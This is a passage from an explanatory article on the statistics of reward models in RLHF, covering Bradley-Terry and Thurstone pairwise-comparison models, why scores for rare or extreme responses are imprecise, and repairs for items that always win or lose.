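# Uncertainty in Reward Model Scores for Rare and Extreme Cases

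## How are preference scores inferred from pairwise choices?

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a numerical score to a response written by an AI system, and responses that people would prefer should get higher scores. Companies that build language models (the systems behind chatbots) use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model using people's judgments of the output instead of a fixed rule about what counts as good. Because nobody can observe a score directly, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A statistical procedure then finds the scores that best account for many such choices.

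Psychologists and statisticians developed this procedure decades before it was used to train neural networks, applying it to handwriting samples, chess players and roast pork. An inferred score is only as reliable as the comparisons that bear on it. It is least certain for kinds of responses that annotators seldom compared, and for responses far better or far worse than those they were compared with.

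### Choosing instead of rating

Quality of this sort has no agreed unit, so if raters gave marks out of ten instead of comparing pairs, one person's 7 might be another's 5. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recommended pairs for experiments where no natural measuring scale exists, and added that in tasting, presenting few samples at a time also limits sensory fatigue. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes comparisons as less biased and more consistent than ratings. In a pair, the rater can see the baseline instead of relying on an unstated one.

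A rating out of 100 can carry more information than a choice between two items, which gives a single bit. But *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments on a variety of tasks in which the average noise per answer was often significantly higher for numeric scores than for comparisons. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) showed that as judgments accumulate, the best achievable error shrinks at the same rate under both formats, up to constant factors. The choice of format therefore depends mainly on how noisy one answer is under each, and hardly at all on the number of items or answers.

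Judging responses side by side and judging them one at a time may not measure the same thing. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored two responses side by side on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the resulting order with scores that annotators had given to responses one at a time. The two were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons. The researchers attribute this to people attending to different qualities when they can see another response. The result is a reason not to treat either format as a neutral measure, but it doesn't show which comes closer to what people want.

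In practice, developers mostly train on comparisons. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), annotators often use a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but even the early work that used eight grades reduced each answer to a win or loss before training. The book also notes that both responses can be wrong, since the winner only has to be better than the other.

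### The two classic formulas

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that one person who sees the same pair twice does not always choose the same way. He supposed that an item (a handwriting specimen, say) strikes the observer as a little better or worse on each occasion, and that these impressions spread around a typical value in a normal curve. The typical value is the item's score. The observer picks whichever item makes the better impression at that moment. Thurstone set out five versions with progressively stronger assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, the impressions of all items have the same spread and vary independently, which gives

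$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The unit of the scale is the spread of one item's impressions. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the difference between two independent impressions has a spread $\sqrt{2}$ times that of either.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at a close relative in 1952. Each item has a positive "worth", and its chance of winning is its share of the pair's combined worth. If we write each worth as $e^{s}$, the rule becomes

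$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and the curve on the right is the logistic function, usually written $\sigma(s_A - s_B)$. Ernst Zermelo had already used the model for chess in 1928. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts this history and gives one of the better reasons for preferring the model, which goes back to Good (1955). If the odds of A over B are 3 to 1 and the odds of B over C are 3 to 2, it seems natural for the odds of A over C to be the product, 9 to 2. Requiring odds to multiply this way forces the curve to be logistic.

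In both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models, the probability that A is chosen over B depends only on the gap between their scores, $s_A - s_B$. A link function converts this gap into a probability. Bradley-Terry uses the logistic function, and Thurstone uses the normal cumulative distribution function.

### One pair, worked by hand

Suppose A beats B in 75 of 100 comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model the estimated gap $g$ is the value that makes the predicted share equal to the observed one:

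$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}} = 0.75 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e^{g} = \frac{0.75}{0.25} = 3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

Thurstone's formula uses the point on the normal curve with 75% of the area below it, which is 0.674, and multiplies it by $\sqrt{2}$ to give a gap of about 0.95. The two answers differ mainly because they are in different units.

If the normal curve is rescaled to match the logistic at a win share of 75%, a win share of 90% gives a score gap of 2.20 under the logistic curve and 2.09 under the normal one, which is close enough for most purposes. Hamilton and colleagues note that fits of the two models are usually very similar. At a win share of 99%, however, the gaps are 4.60 and 3.79, so the size of a large gap depends noticeably on which curve was chosen in advance.

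### Adding a third item

Suppose we add C and compare each pair 100 times. B beats C 60 times and A beats C 80 times. The A–B result gives a gap of 1.10 and the B–C result gives a gap of 0.41, so A should lead C by 1.50. But the direct comparison of A with C gives a gap of only $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so no set of three scores reproduces all three results exactly.

Maximum likelihood settles the matter. For any candidate set of scores, the model gives the probability of every choice that people made; multiply those probabilities together, and keep the scores for which the product is largest. It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply small numbers, so the quantity to maximize is

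$$\ell(s) = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\,\ln \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of times item $i$ beat item $j$. For the three items here the maximum lies at gaps of 1.06 between A and B, 0.37 between B and C, and so 1.43 between A and C. The A–B gap has moved from 1.10 although nobody compared A with B again, because C carries indirect information about both. At the maximum each item's predicted total of wins also equals its actual total: the fit gives A about 74 wins over B and 81 over C, which together make the 155 that A really won.

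Pairwise choices can be used to score two items relative to each other even if they were never compared directly. Bradley analyses a taste test of four variations of one product, with 372 judgments in all, in which nobody compared the third variation with the fourth. The fitted model still gives them worths of 0.229 and 0.143, which imply a 62% chance that a taster would prefer the third. This estimate depends entirely on how each did against the other two, and on the model being right. Bradley's test of the fit gave no reason to doubt the model here, and in his long experience with food data it usually fitted well. When it didn't, he often found that an item had some characteristic the others lacked. Such failures might matter more for language than for food, since two replies can differ in accuracy and in tone at the same time.

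### Only gaps are measured

Adding 5 to every score in the example leaves each gap unchanged, since $(s_A + 5) - (s_B + 5) = s_A - s_B$, so each probability and the whole likelihood are unchanged too. Both sets of scores therefore fit the choices equally well, however many choices are collected. Analysts select one set by convention. Shah and colleagues make the scores sum to zero, and Bradley makes the worths sum to one. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean "neutral" or "acceptable", and a group of responses that are all bad gets the same scores as a group that are all good if the gaps are the same.

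A second condition is that the comparisons must link all the items, either directly or through other items. The comparison graph shows these links, with a point for each item and a line between any two that people compared. If the graph splits into two pieces with no line between them, one can raise every score in one piece by the same amount, however large, without changing the likelihood. The data therefore can't determine the gap between the two sets of scores. The taste test meets this condition because people compared both the third and fourth variations with the first and second.

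### From a table of scores to a network

A table with one score per item works for four variations of a product. It is hopeless for language, where a response may appear in a single comparison and never again, and where the developer wants scores for responses that nobody has judged. A reward model replaces the table with a function. Developers usually take a trained language model and attach a small layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into one number, $r_\theta(x, y)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\theta$ the network's adjustable weights. For each pair the training loss is

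$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

with $y_c$ the response that the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one that the annotator rejected. Averaged over all pairs, this is the log-likelihood from the three-item example with its sign reversed, so that making the loss small makes the likelihood large. If the network puts the chosen response ahead by 1.10, the loss for that pair is 0.29. If it puts the chosen response behind by the same amount, the loss is 1.39 and the push on the weights is three times as strong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a single pass through the data as the most common practice, to avoid overfitting.

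Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a survey for statisticians, not the book of the same name), describe the simplest case, in which the language model's internal representation is a fixed list of features (4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model) and the score is a weighted sum of them. Fitting the reward model is then ordinary logistic regression on the differences in features between chosen and rejected responses. The comparisons determine the weights, and because any new text has features, it also gets a score, even if it is a kind of response that no annotator ever saw.

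Developers then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Alternatively, they leave the language model unchanged, generate several responses to a prompt, and keep the highest-scoring one.

The free constant now becomes a free constant for every prompt. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, so one can add any quantity $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone, and it cancels:

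$$\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) + c(x)\big) - \big(r_\theta(x,y_r) + c(x)\big) = r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)$$

A reply about cooking that scores 4 is not necessarily better than a reply about tax that scores 2. The network produces some overall score level for each prompt, because all prompts share its weights, but no term in the loss penalises a wrong level. This is harmless when picking the best of several replies to one question, but it is a problem when applying a single cut-off, such as "show nothing below 1", across all questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts held-out choices, by its calibration and by the behaviour it leads to, and not reading its raw score as an absolute amount of value.

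### What "uncertain" means here

Return to A and B. Another hundred comparisons would probably not split exactly 75 to 25, and the estimated gap would come out a little different. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value over many such repetitions. *Fisher information* measures how sharply the data pin down an unknown number, and its inverse approximates the variance of the estimate, so the standard error is roughly one over its square root. In the Bradley–Terry model a single comparison contributes information $p(1-p)$ about the gap, where $p$ is the probability that A wins. For A and B that makes

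$$I = 100 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 18.75, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{18.75}} \approx 0.23$$

A conventional 95% interval for the gap is about 0.65 to 1.55, which corresponds to a true win share of 66% to 83%.

This is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of data. With 10,000 comparisons the standard error would be about 0.02, but 25 people in every hundred would still prefer B. *Label noise* is this variation in the choices themselves, and more comparisons give a better measure of it but don't remove it. Some of it lies within one person, as Thurstone supposed, and some lies between people. Thurstone thought it safe enough to pool a group's judgments unless prejudices for or against some feature split the group. Bradley gives a small example in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. One judge chose the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons,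 and the other chose it in 7 of 10. Pooled, that diet won 8 of 20, which looks like mild dislike even though one judge rarely chose it and the other usually did.

Label noise also determines the scale of the scores. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the score gap by $\beta$, a number that represents each annotator's reliability. If $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0.5, A wins about 63 times in 100 instead of 75, even though neither A nor B has changed. An analyst who ignores $\beta$ would then report a gap of 0.55 instead of 1.10.

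A *rare case* is an item, or a kind of response, with few or no relevant comparisons. If annotators have compared a certain reply in Welsh with a rival only four times, and it won twice, the estimated gap is zero and the information is $4 \times 0.25 = 1$. The standard error is therefore about 1.0, although the approximation is poor with so few comparisons. An *extreme case* is an item whose score is far from the scores of the items it was compared with. If an excellent English reply was compared with the same poor rival 100 times and won 99, the estimated gap is $\ln 99 \approx 4.60$. The information is only $100 \times 0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.99$, because a nearly certain result reveals little about the size of the gap. The standard error is again about 1.0, even though the English reply has 25 times as many comparisons as the Welsh one.

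## Why are rare and extreme scores the least precise?

The Welsh and English replies had the same standard error for different reasons, both of which follow from $p(1-p)$, the information in a single comparison.

### What one comparison is worth

Let $g$ be the gap between A and B, and $p = \sigma(g)$ the chance that annotators choose A. One choice adds $\ln p$ to the log-likelihood if A wins and $\ln(1-p)$ if A loses. The logistic curve has slope $dp/dg = p(1-p)$, so a small increase in $g$ raises the log-likelihood at the rate $1-p$ after a win and lowers it at the rate $p$ after a loss. Fisher information is the average of the squared rate:

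$$I(g) = p\,(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 = p(1-p)$$

When A is almost sure to win, a win barely changes the estimate because $1-p$ is close to zero. A loss would change it a lot, but losses are rare.

This can seem backwards, since the win share itself is easier to measure at the extremes. Its standard error after 100 comparisons is 5 percentage points at a gap of 0 and only 0.8 points at a gap of 5. The trouble comes in turning the share into a gap, which means dividing the error by the slope of the curve:

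$$\text{SE}(g) \approx \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

The curve is about 38 times flatter at a gap of 5 than at 0, so although the error in the share is six times smaller there, the resulting error in the gap is six times larger.

| Gap | Win probability | Information per comparison | Standard error after 100 comparisons | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.20 |
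|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 0.23 | 128 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 0.31 | 239 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | 0.47 | 554 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.75 | 1,416 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 1.23 | 3,761 |

These figures assume that the opponent's score is already known. A gap of 1 reduces the information by only about a fifth. Beyond a gap of about 3, information falls almost in proportion to $e^{-g}$, so each further point multiplies the comparisons needed by roughly 2.7. The 1.23 in the bottom row is only nominal, because at that gap A has about an even chance of winning all 100 comparisons, in which case the gap has no finite maximum likelihood estimate.

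For example, *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the manual for Turner and Firth's software package BradleyTerry2, treats each citation between statistics journals as a win for the journal cited. *Biometrika* beat the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* by 498 to 320, and beat *Communications in Statistics* by 730 to 33. The totals are similar (818 and 763), but $n\,p(1-p)$, which measures the information about the score gap, is about 195 for the closer contest and 32 for the lopsided one. The lopsided record therefore provides about as much information about its gap as 126 evenly split citations would. The true errors are probably larger in both cases because, as the manual notes, citations within one paper are hardly independent.

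### Few comparisons and uninformative ones

Most items meet several opponents. If the opponents' scores are known, the information simply adds up. With $n_{ij}$ comparisons between items $i$ and $j$,

$$I_i = \sum_j n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij}), \qquad \text{Var}(\hat{s}_i) \approx \frac{1}{I_i}$$

where $\hat{s}_i$ is the estimated score. A rare item has few comparisons to add up, and an extreme item has comparisons that each contribute little. The sum equals the number of comparisons times their average information, so the two causes multiply. The standard errors for one item look like this:

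| | Opponents at a gap of 0 | Opponents at a gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 comparisons | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 25 comparisons | 0.40 | 1.50 |

Cutting the number of comparisons to a sixteenth multiplies the standard error by 4. Moving the opponents to a score gap of 4 multiplies it by about 3.8, and doing both multiplies it by 15. This combination is probably common, since unusually good or bad kinds of response will often be rare in the data.

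In practice the opponents' scores are estimates too. Yan, Xu and Yang (2011), in *Grouped sparse paired comparisons in the Bradley-Terry model*, use an approximation for the gap between two items that adds their separate variances:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{s}_i - \hat{s}_j) \approx \frac{1}{I_i} + \frac{1}{I_j}$$

The less certain item therefore accounts for most of the uncertainty in the gap between two scores. If $I_i = 100$ and $I_j = 1$, the standard error of the gap is 1.005, and more data on item $i$ against other opponents cannot bring it below 1.

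Yan and colleagues also simulated about a hundred competitors arranged in a row of groups. Each competitor faced only those in their own group and the neighbouring groups. With five groups and equal competitors, the average 95% interval for a score was 1.82 wide. It grew to 3.79 when the best competitors had 100 times the worth of the weakest, a score gap of 4.6. The widths rose to 2.68 and 4.87 with ten groups, where each competitor had fewer opponents and longer chains of matches linked the ends of the row.

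These widths probably understate the loss of precision, because they cover only the runs that produced finite estimates. At the wider spread of worths, 37% of the five-group runs and 88% of the ten-group runs failed to produce them. In the five-group runs with finite estimates, the intervals for one pair from the middle of the row still contained the true gap about 96% of the time, so the standard errors had grown by roughly the right amount.

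Theoretical results show a similar pattern, with larger numbers. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) uses the fact that the information in one comparison is between $1/(4e^{\kappa})$ and $1/4$, where $\kappa$ is the distance between the highest and lowest true scores. Its limits on the error grow with $e^{\kappa}$. *Parameter Estimation for Generalized Thurstone Choice Models* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2016) has a comparable factor in its limit on the average squared error. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this factor is $(e^{\kappa}+1)^2$ if the scores fill the allowed range, or about 70 for a range of 2 and about 3,090 for a range of 4.

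Such factors are worst cases. At a gap of 5, the floor $1/(4e^{\kappa})$ is 0.0017, while the actual information is 0.0066. The main theorems of Han and colleagues assume that the spread of scores stays bounded as items are added. They say that a slowly growing spread would also be manageable, but their proofs don't cover a best item whose lead over the rest keeps growing.

### Extreme items among near equals

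Scores at the top of a scale can still be precise, because the information in a comparison depends on the gap between the two items, not on their position on the scale. Comparing two superb replies gives as much information about the gap between them as comparing two mediocre replies that are equally far apart.

Suppose annotators compare two excellent replies, E1 and E2, 400 times and split evenly. The estimated gap between their scores then has a standard error of 0.10. Suppose they also compare E1 with an ordinary reply, M, 25 times, at a true gap of 3, and never compare E2 with M. The estimated gap between E1 and M is much less precise, with a standard error of 0.94. The standard error for E2 and M is slightly larger, at 0.95, even though E2 has been compared 400 times.

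The general rule treats the comparison graph as an electrical circuit, in which each line between two items is a wire with conductance $n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$. Han and colleagues show that, in large and sufficiently well-connected graphs, the variance of an estimated gap is approximately the *effective resistance* between the two items. This is the resistance a meter would show with one probe on each item. Resistances along a chain add, and alternative routes between the same two points lower the total.

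The chain from E2 to M runs through E1. Its resistance is 0.010 for the E2–E1 link plus 0.885 for the E1–M link. Doubling the comparisons between the two excellent replies would lower the standard error of the E2–M gap only from 0.946 to 0.943. Comparing E2 directly with M 25 times would lower it to 0.67.

College football has this structure. Yan and colleagues describe 120 American teams, most of them in 11 conferences, where a team plays about 8 to 11 games within its conference and meets at most 3 teams from other conferences. A team's place within its conference can be fairly clear, while the standing of the whole conference depends on only a few games. If the best teams were all in one conference, their scores would be extreme and their order among themselves would be clear, but their standing relative to all other teams would be uncertain.

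Intermediate items can remove much of this imprecision. If two replies are 6 points apart, 400 direct comparisons leave a standard error of about 1.01 on the gap, because the better reply wins 99.75% of the time. Spreading the same 400 comparisons over a ladder with two intermediate replies, in steps of 2 points each, reduces the standard error to 0.46. An extreme item's score relative to the middle is therefore imprecise only if few comparisons span the distance between them or if those comparisons are too one-sided.

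For graphs in which each pair meets at most once and there is no bottleneck, Han and colleagues prove that the effective resistance between items $i$ and $j$, before weighting by $p(1-p)$, is close to $1/d_i + 1/d_j$, where $d_i$ is the number of opponents that item $i$ has met. An analyst can then judge the precision of the gap between two items from their own records, as in the approximation by Yan and colleagues. If the graph has a bottleneck, the gap can be poorly determined even when both items have met many opponents.

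The variance also leaves out systematic error. Han and colleagues work through a case in which two items are never compared with each other, but each is compared $L$ times with each of $m$ intermediaries. One item scores $\ln 2$ above the intermediaries and the other $\ln 2$ below. The estimated gap between the two has a standard error of about $3/\sqrt{mL}$ and an average overshoot of about $3/(4L)$. Adding intermediaries shrinks the standard error but not the overshoot, because each intermediary has so few comparisons of its own. With 10,000 intermediaries and 100 comparisons per pair, the standard error is 0.003 and the overshoot is 0.0075. The overshoot is tiny compared with the true gap of 1.39, but an analyst who trusted the standard error would be too confident.

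### Sparse graphs in practice

With many items, most pairs are never compared. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews how few comparisons are enough if the pairs are chosen at random. Each pair needs a chance of about $\ln n / n$ of being compared, where $n$ is the number of items. For 1,000 items, this means about 7 opponents each, or roughly 3,500 of the 499,500 possible pairs. Much below this threshold, some items will probably have no opponents. Statisticians have proved limits on the largest error among all the scores when comparisons are about this sparse, but the result depends on random pairing.

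In real data, some items are compared far more often than others. The review notes that seldom-compared items can then slow the convergence of estimates for the well-compared ones, which is why proofs that justify the usual standard errors tend to require some balance in the counts. It lists a unified theory for uneven graphs as an open problem. Han, Luo and Xu, who helped write the review, have since made some progress towards one by bounding the error in any fixed graph that is sufficiently well connected.

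Preference data for language models fall far short of such conditions. Fang and colleagues count about 160,000 comparisons of 320,000 responses in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of judgments on helpfulness and harmlessness. Each response therefore appears about once, and the comparison graph consists largely of separate pairs. In Chatbot Arena, people compare replies from different language models, but the scores are for the models, not the replies. It has 136,000 comparisons among 53 models, or over 5,000 per model.

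Fang and colleagues point out that the separate pairs do no harm when one shared function scores every response, as a reward model does. The function's weights link the pairs in place of shared opponents. But however large the dataset is, it contains little information about a feature's weight if few pairs differ in that feature, or if the pairs that do are all one-sided. The rare case is then a kind of response, such as replies in Welsh, rather than a single item.

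### What the zero point does to a standard error

A single score's standard error depends on which score is set to zero. The BradleyTerry2 package sets one item's score to zero by default, which in the citation data is *Biometrika*. Using the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* as the reference instead raises every journal's score by 0.48 without changing any predicted win. It does change the standard errors, because the reference item has a standard error of zero by definition and every other item gets the standard error of the gap between its score and the reference's.

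Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, show how misleading intervals can be when they depend on the choice of reference. In March 2020 their department at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed its members on their favourite online activities during the pandemic, and 52 people made 750 comparisons among 21 activities. The software made "Virtual Meeting" the reference because it came first in the data. It also had the fewest comparisons, only 8. Every other activity had a very wide interval, and hardly any of them could be told apart. When the researchers made the scores sum to zero instead, "Virtual Meeting" had a wide interval and most of the others had narrow ones.

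As a rough calculation, if all the activities were equally popular and the remaining comparisons were evenly spread, "Virtual Meeting", with 8 comparisons, would have information of $8 \times 0.25 = 2$, and each of the others, with about 75, would have about 19. The score of an ordinary activity would then have a standard error of about 0.23 when measured from the average and about 0.74 when measured from "Virtual Meeting". The gap between two ordinary activities would have a standard error of 0.33 either way.

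Wu and colleagues prove that making the scores sum to zero minimizes the total of their variances, so they recommend it, and Fang and colleagues repeat the advice. This constraint makes a list of scores easier to read, because the uncertainty appears beside the items that cause it, but it adds no information about any pair of items.

Even with a well-chosen reference, the standard errors of individual scores don't show how certain a comparison between two other items is. In the manual's baseball example, the reference is Baltimore, the weakest of seven teams. Milwaukee's score is 1.58 and Detroit's is 1.44, each with a standard error of 0.34. Both errors include Baltimore's share of the uncertainty, which cancels in a comparison of Milwaukee with Detroit, so the two errors alone are not enough to work out how certain that comparison is. Because a reward model's overall level for each prompt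 is arbitrary, the useful figure is the standard error of the gap between two replies to the same prompt.

### The curve at the ends

All the standard errors so far take the logistic curve for granted. The normal curve gives similar gaps for moderate win shares but not for a share of 99%, and BradleyTerry2 also offers the Cauchy curve, which approaches certainty much more slowly than the other two. If all three are scaled to agree at a win share of 75%, they turn other win shares into these gaps:

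| Win share | Logistic | Normal | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.09 | 3.38 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.79 | 35 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 5.03 | 350 |

Few people would use the Cauchy curve for this purpose, but it shows that we can infer little about distance from a high win share until we have picked a curve. Even the two standard curves give gaps that differ by 1.87 at a win share of 99.9%. More data would not reduce this difference, even though a million comparisons would bring the standard error of the logistic gap down to about 0.03.

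The reported precision also depends on the curve. The English reply's 99 wins in 100 give a gap of 4.60 with a standard error of 1.0 under the logistic curve, 3.79 with a standard error of 0.6 under the normal curve, and 35 with a standard error of about 35 under the Cauchy curve. None of these standard errors accounts for the possibility that the curve is wrong.

Vojnovic and Yun cite earlier researchers, such as Stern in 1992, who argued that the different models perform about equally well on real data. But they find that the number of choices needed for a given accuracy depends on the assumed distribution of impressions. For evenly matched pairs, though, the difference is modest: their formula implies only about 29% more comparisons under Thurstone's normal impressions than under the Bradley–Terry model, if the impressions have the same variance in both. Similar performance is also to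 be expected if most comparisons in ordinary datasets are between items of roughly similar quality, where the models' curves nearly coincide, so it is weak evidence about gaps of 5 or 7.

The order of the scores is more reliable than the spacing between them. Under any of these curves, a larger gap means a higher chance of winning, so an item that wins 99.9% of the time against some opponent scores above one that wins 99% of the time against the same opponent, but how far above depends on the curve. Fang and colleagues mention recent work that estimates the curve along with the scores instead of assuming its form, which should help wherever there are enough comparisons to show its shape.

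There are seldom enough comparisons at the extremes of the score range to show which curve correctly converts score differences into win shares. With only two items, any of the curves can reproduce any win share, so testing them requires a third. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the logistic curve implies that A loses to C about 12 times in 1,000, and the normal curve implies about 5. Telling these apart takes up to a thousand comparisons of A with C, even if the other two win shares are known exactly, and developers have little reason to pay annotators for a thousand answers that are almost all the same.

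## What score should an item get if it always wins or always loses?

The excellent English reply won 99 of its 100 comparisons, which put it 4.60 ahead of its rival. If the one dissenting annotator had agreed with the rest, the gap would have no finite estimate. For 100 wins and no losses the log-likelihood is

$$\ell(g) = 100 \ln \sigma(g) = -100 \ln\left(1+e^{-g}\right)$$

The log-likelihood of 100 straight wins has slope $100\,(1-\sigma(g))$, which is positive at every gap $g$, so raising the reply's score always improves the fit. The probability of 100 straight wins is 0.8% at a gap of 3, 51% at 5, 91% at 7 and 99.5% at 10, and it approaches 100% without reaching it. Such a record supports a lower limit on the score, because a small gap would make it unlikely, but it sets no upper limit. Similarly, losing every comparison supports an upper limit on an item's score but sets no lower limit.

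### When a finite estimate exists

*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) recounts that Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957 proved that all the estimates are finite if and only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Wu and colleagues express this condition using a graph with an arrow from winner to loser for every result, where the arrows must lead from every item to every other, directly or through other items. This is stricter than requiring a connected comparison graph, which ignores who won.

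The condition can fail even if every item has both won and lost. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) gives an example with four items. Item 1 beat item 2 twice and lost to it once, item 4 beat item 3 twice and lost to it once, and item 1 beat item 4 in their only comparison. Items 1 and 2 have never lost to item 3 or 4, so raising their scores together always improves the fit.

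Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, work out the fitted win probability for each pair of items in such cases. If chains of wins lead from each item to the other, the probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a chain runs in only one direction, the item at its winning end beats the other with probability 1. If there is no chain, any probability fits equally well. In Yan's example, item 2 beat item 1, which beat item 4, which beat item 3. The fit therefore makes item 2 certain to beat item 3, although nobody compared them and only the choice of item 1 over item 4 links the two halves.

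Rare items are the most likely to fail the condition. An item with only one comparison always fails it, because it has either no wins or no losses. If an item is evenly matched with its opponents, the chance that it wins or loses every comparison is 12.5% with 4 comparisons and 0.2% with 10. If it is 3 points better than its opponents, the chance that it wins every comparison is 82% with 4 and 62% with 10. An item that is both rare and extreme will therefore often have no finite estimate.

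Software doesn't always warn that an estimate is infinite. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) fits the Bradley–Terry model to 262 basketball games from the start of the NBA's 2014–15 season, when the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of theirs. A standard R function put the team 19.24 points below the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97 and no warning. Both numbers should be infinite, and the reported values only reflect where the algorithm stopped. Anyone who relied on them would find no significant difference between the 76ers and the Spurs, who had won 13 of their 17 games.

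### What each repair assumes

Educational testers have the same difficulty with a pupil who answers every question correctly. *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* (Wright, 1998) lists eight ways to give such a pupil a finite score. All eight assume that the test was chosen to suit the pupil, and that the true score is therefore probably only a little beyond the range the test can measure.

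The simplest fix is to subtract a fraction of a win from a perfect record and add the same fraction to a winless one. Smaller fractions give more extreme scores. Winsteps' *EXTRSC= extreme score correction for extreme measures*, a manual page for testing software, lists a default of 0.3 and recommendations of 0.5 and 0.167, and states that no size is correct.

Another fix is to add imaginary results. The analyst can give each item half a win and half a loss against an imaginary average item. This assumes that any item could sometimes win or lose against an average opponent, and it pulls all scores towards the middle. Alternatively, the analyst can give each item one win over a very weak imaginary item and one loss to a very strong one. This has less effect on scores near the middle, but the analyst has to decide how weak and how strong to make them.

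A prior makes the assumption explicit by stating how probable each score is before any comparisons are made. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, shows that a flat prior gives the same estimate as maximum likelihood and so still requires Ford's condition. He recommends a normal distribution or one related to the logistic, because both treat all items alike, treat wins and losses symmetrically, and leave the other scores unchanged when an item with no comparisons is added. The analyst still has to choose the width of the distribution.

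Firth's 1993 bias reduction method needs no such choice. It adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix to the log-likelihood. As a score goes to infinity, the determinant falls to zero and its logarithm to minus infinity, so the scores that maximize the total must be finite. Kosmidis and Firth prove this for logistic regression in general, and show that the method pulls the fitted probabilities towards even odds. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* notes that the effect is often quite small when the ordinary estimates exist.

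Finally, an analyst can cap the range of scores, on the assumption that no true score lies outside it.

The repairs give quite different answers. Suppose an unbeaten item has met only one opponent, whose score is known to be zero, the average:

| Repair | Score after 4 wins | Score after 100 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 0.5 of a win | 1.95 | 5.29 |
| Subtract 0.3 of a win | 2.51 | 5.81 |
| Subtract 0.167 of a win | 3.13 | 6.39 |
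| Add half a win and half a loss against an average item | 2.20 | 5.30 |
| Add a win over an item at −5 and a loss to an item at +5 | 3.26 | 5.20 |
| Normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 | 1.04 | 3.36 |
| Normal prior with a standard deviation of 2 | 1.97 | 4.48 |
| Firth's method | 2.20 | 5.30 |
| Cap at 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Firth's method gives the same score here as adding half a win and half a loss, though the two generally differ when there are several items. The capped score doesn't depend on the number of wins, so the item with 4 wins gets the same score as the item with 100.

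A finite score also comes with a finite standard error, which can make the score look more certain than it is. Kosmidis and Firth point out that a fixed set of comparisons has only finitely many possible results, so the usual formula can produce only finitely many intervals. If the true score is extreme enough, none of them contains it. In the example with 100 comparisons, the highest 95% interval under Firth's method ends at about 8.1, so coverage is zero for any true gap above that.

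Yan's four-item example shows which scores are sensitive to the repair. He adds a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a win in each direction to every pair that had met. As $\varepsilon$ falls from 2 to 0.001, the gap between items 1 and 2, which had each beaten the other, rises from 0.29 to 0.69. The gap between items 1 and 4 rises from 0.41 to 6.91, and would keep rising without limit as $\varepsilon$ approached 0. The order of the four items stays the same as $\varepsilon$ changes. But an older version of the method, which adds the fraction to all pairs, even those that had not met, puts item 2 above item 4 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and below it when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5.

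### A test on basketball teams

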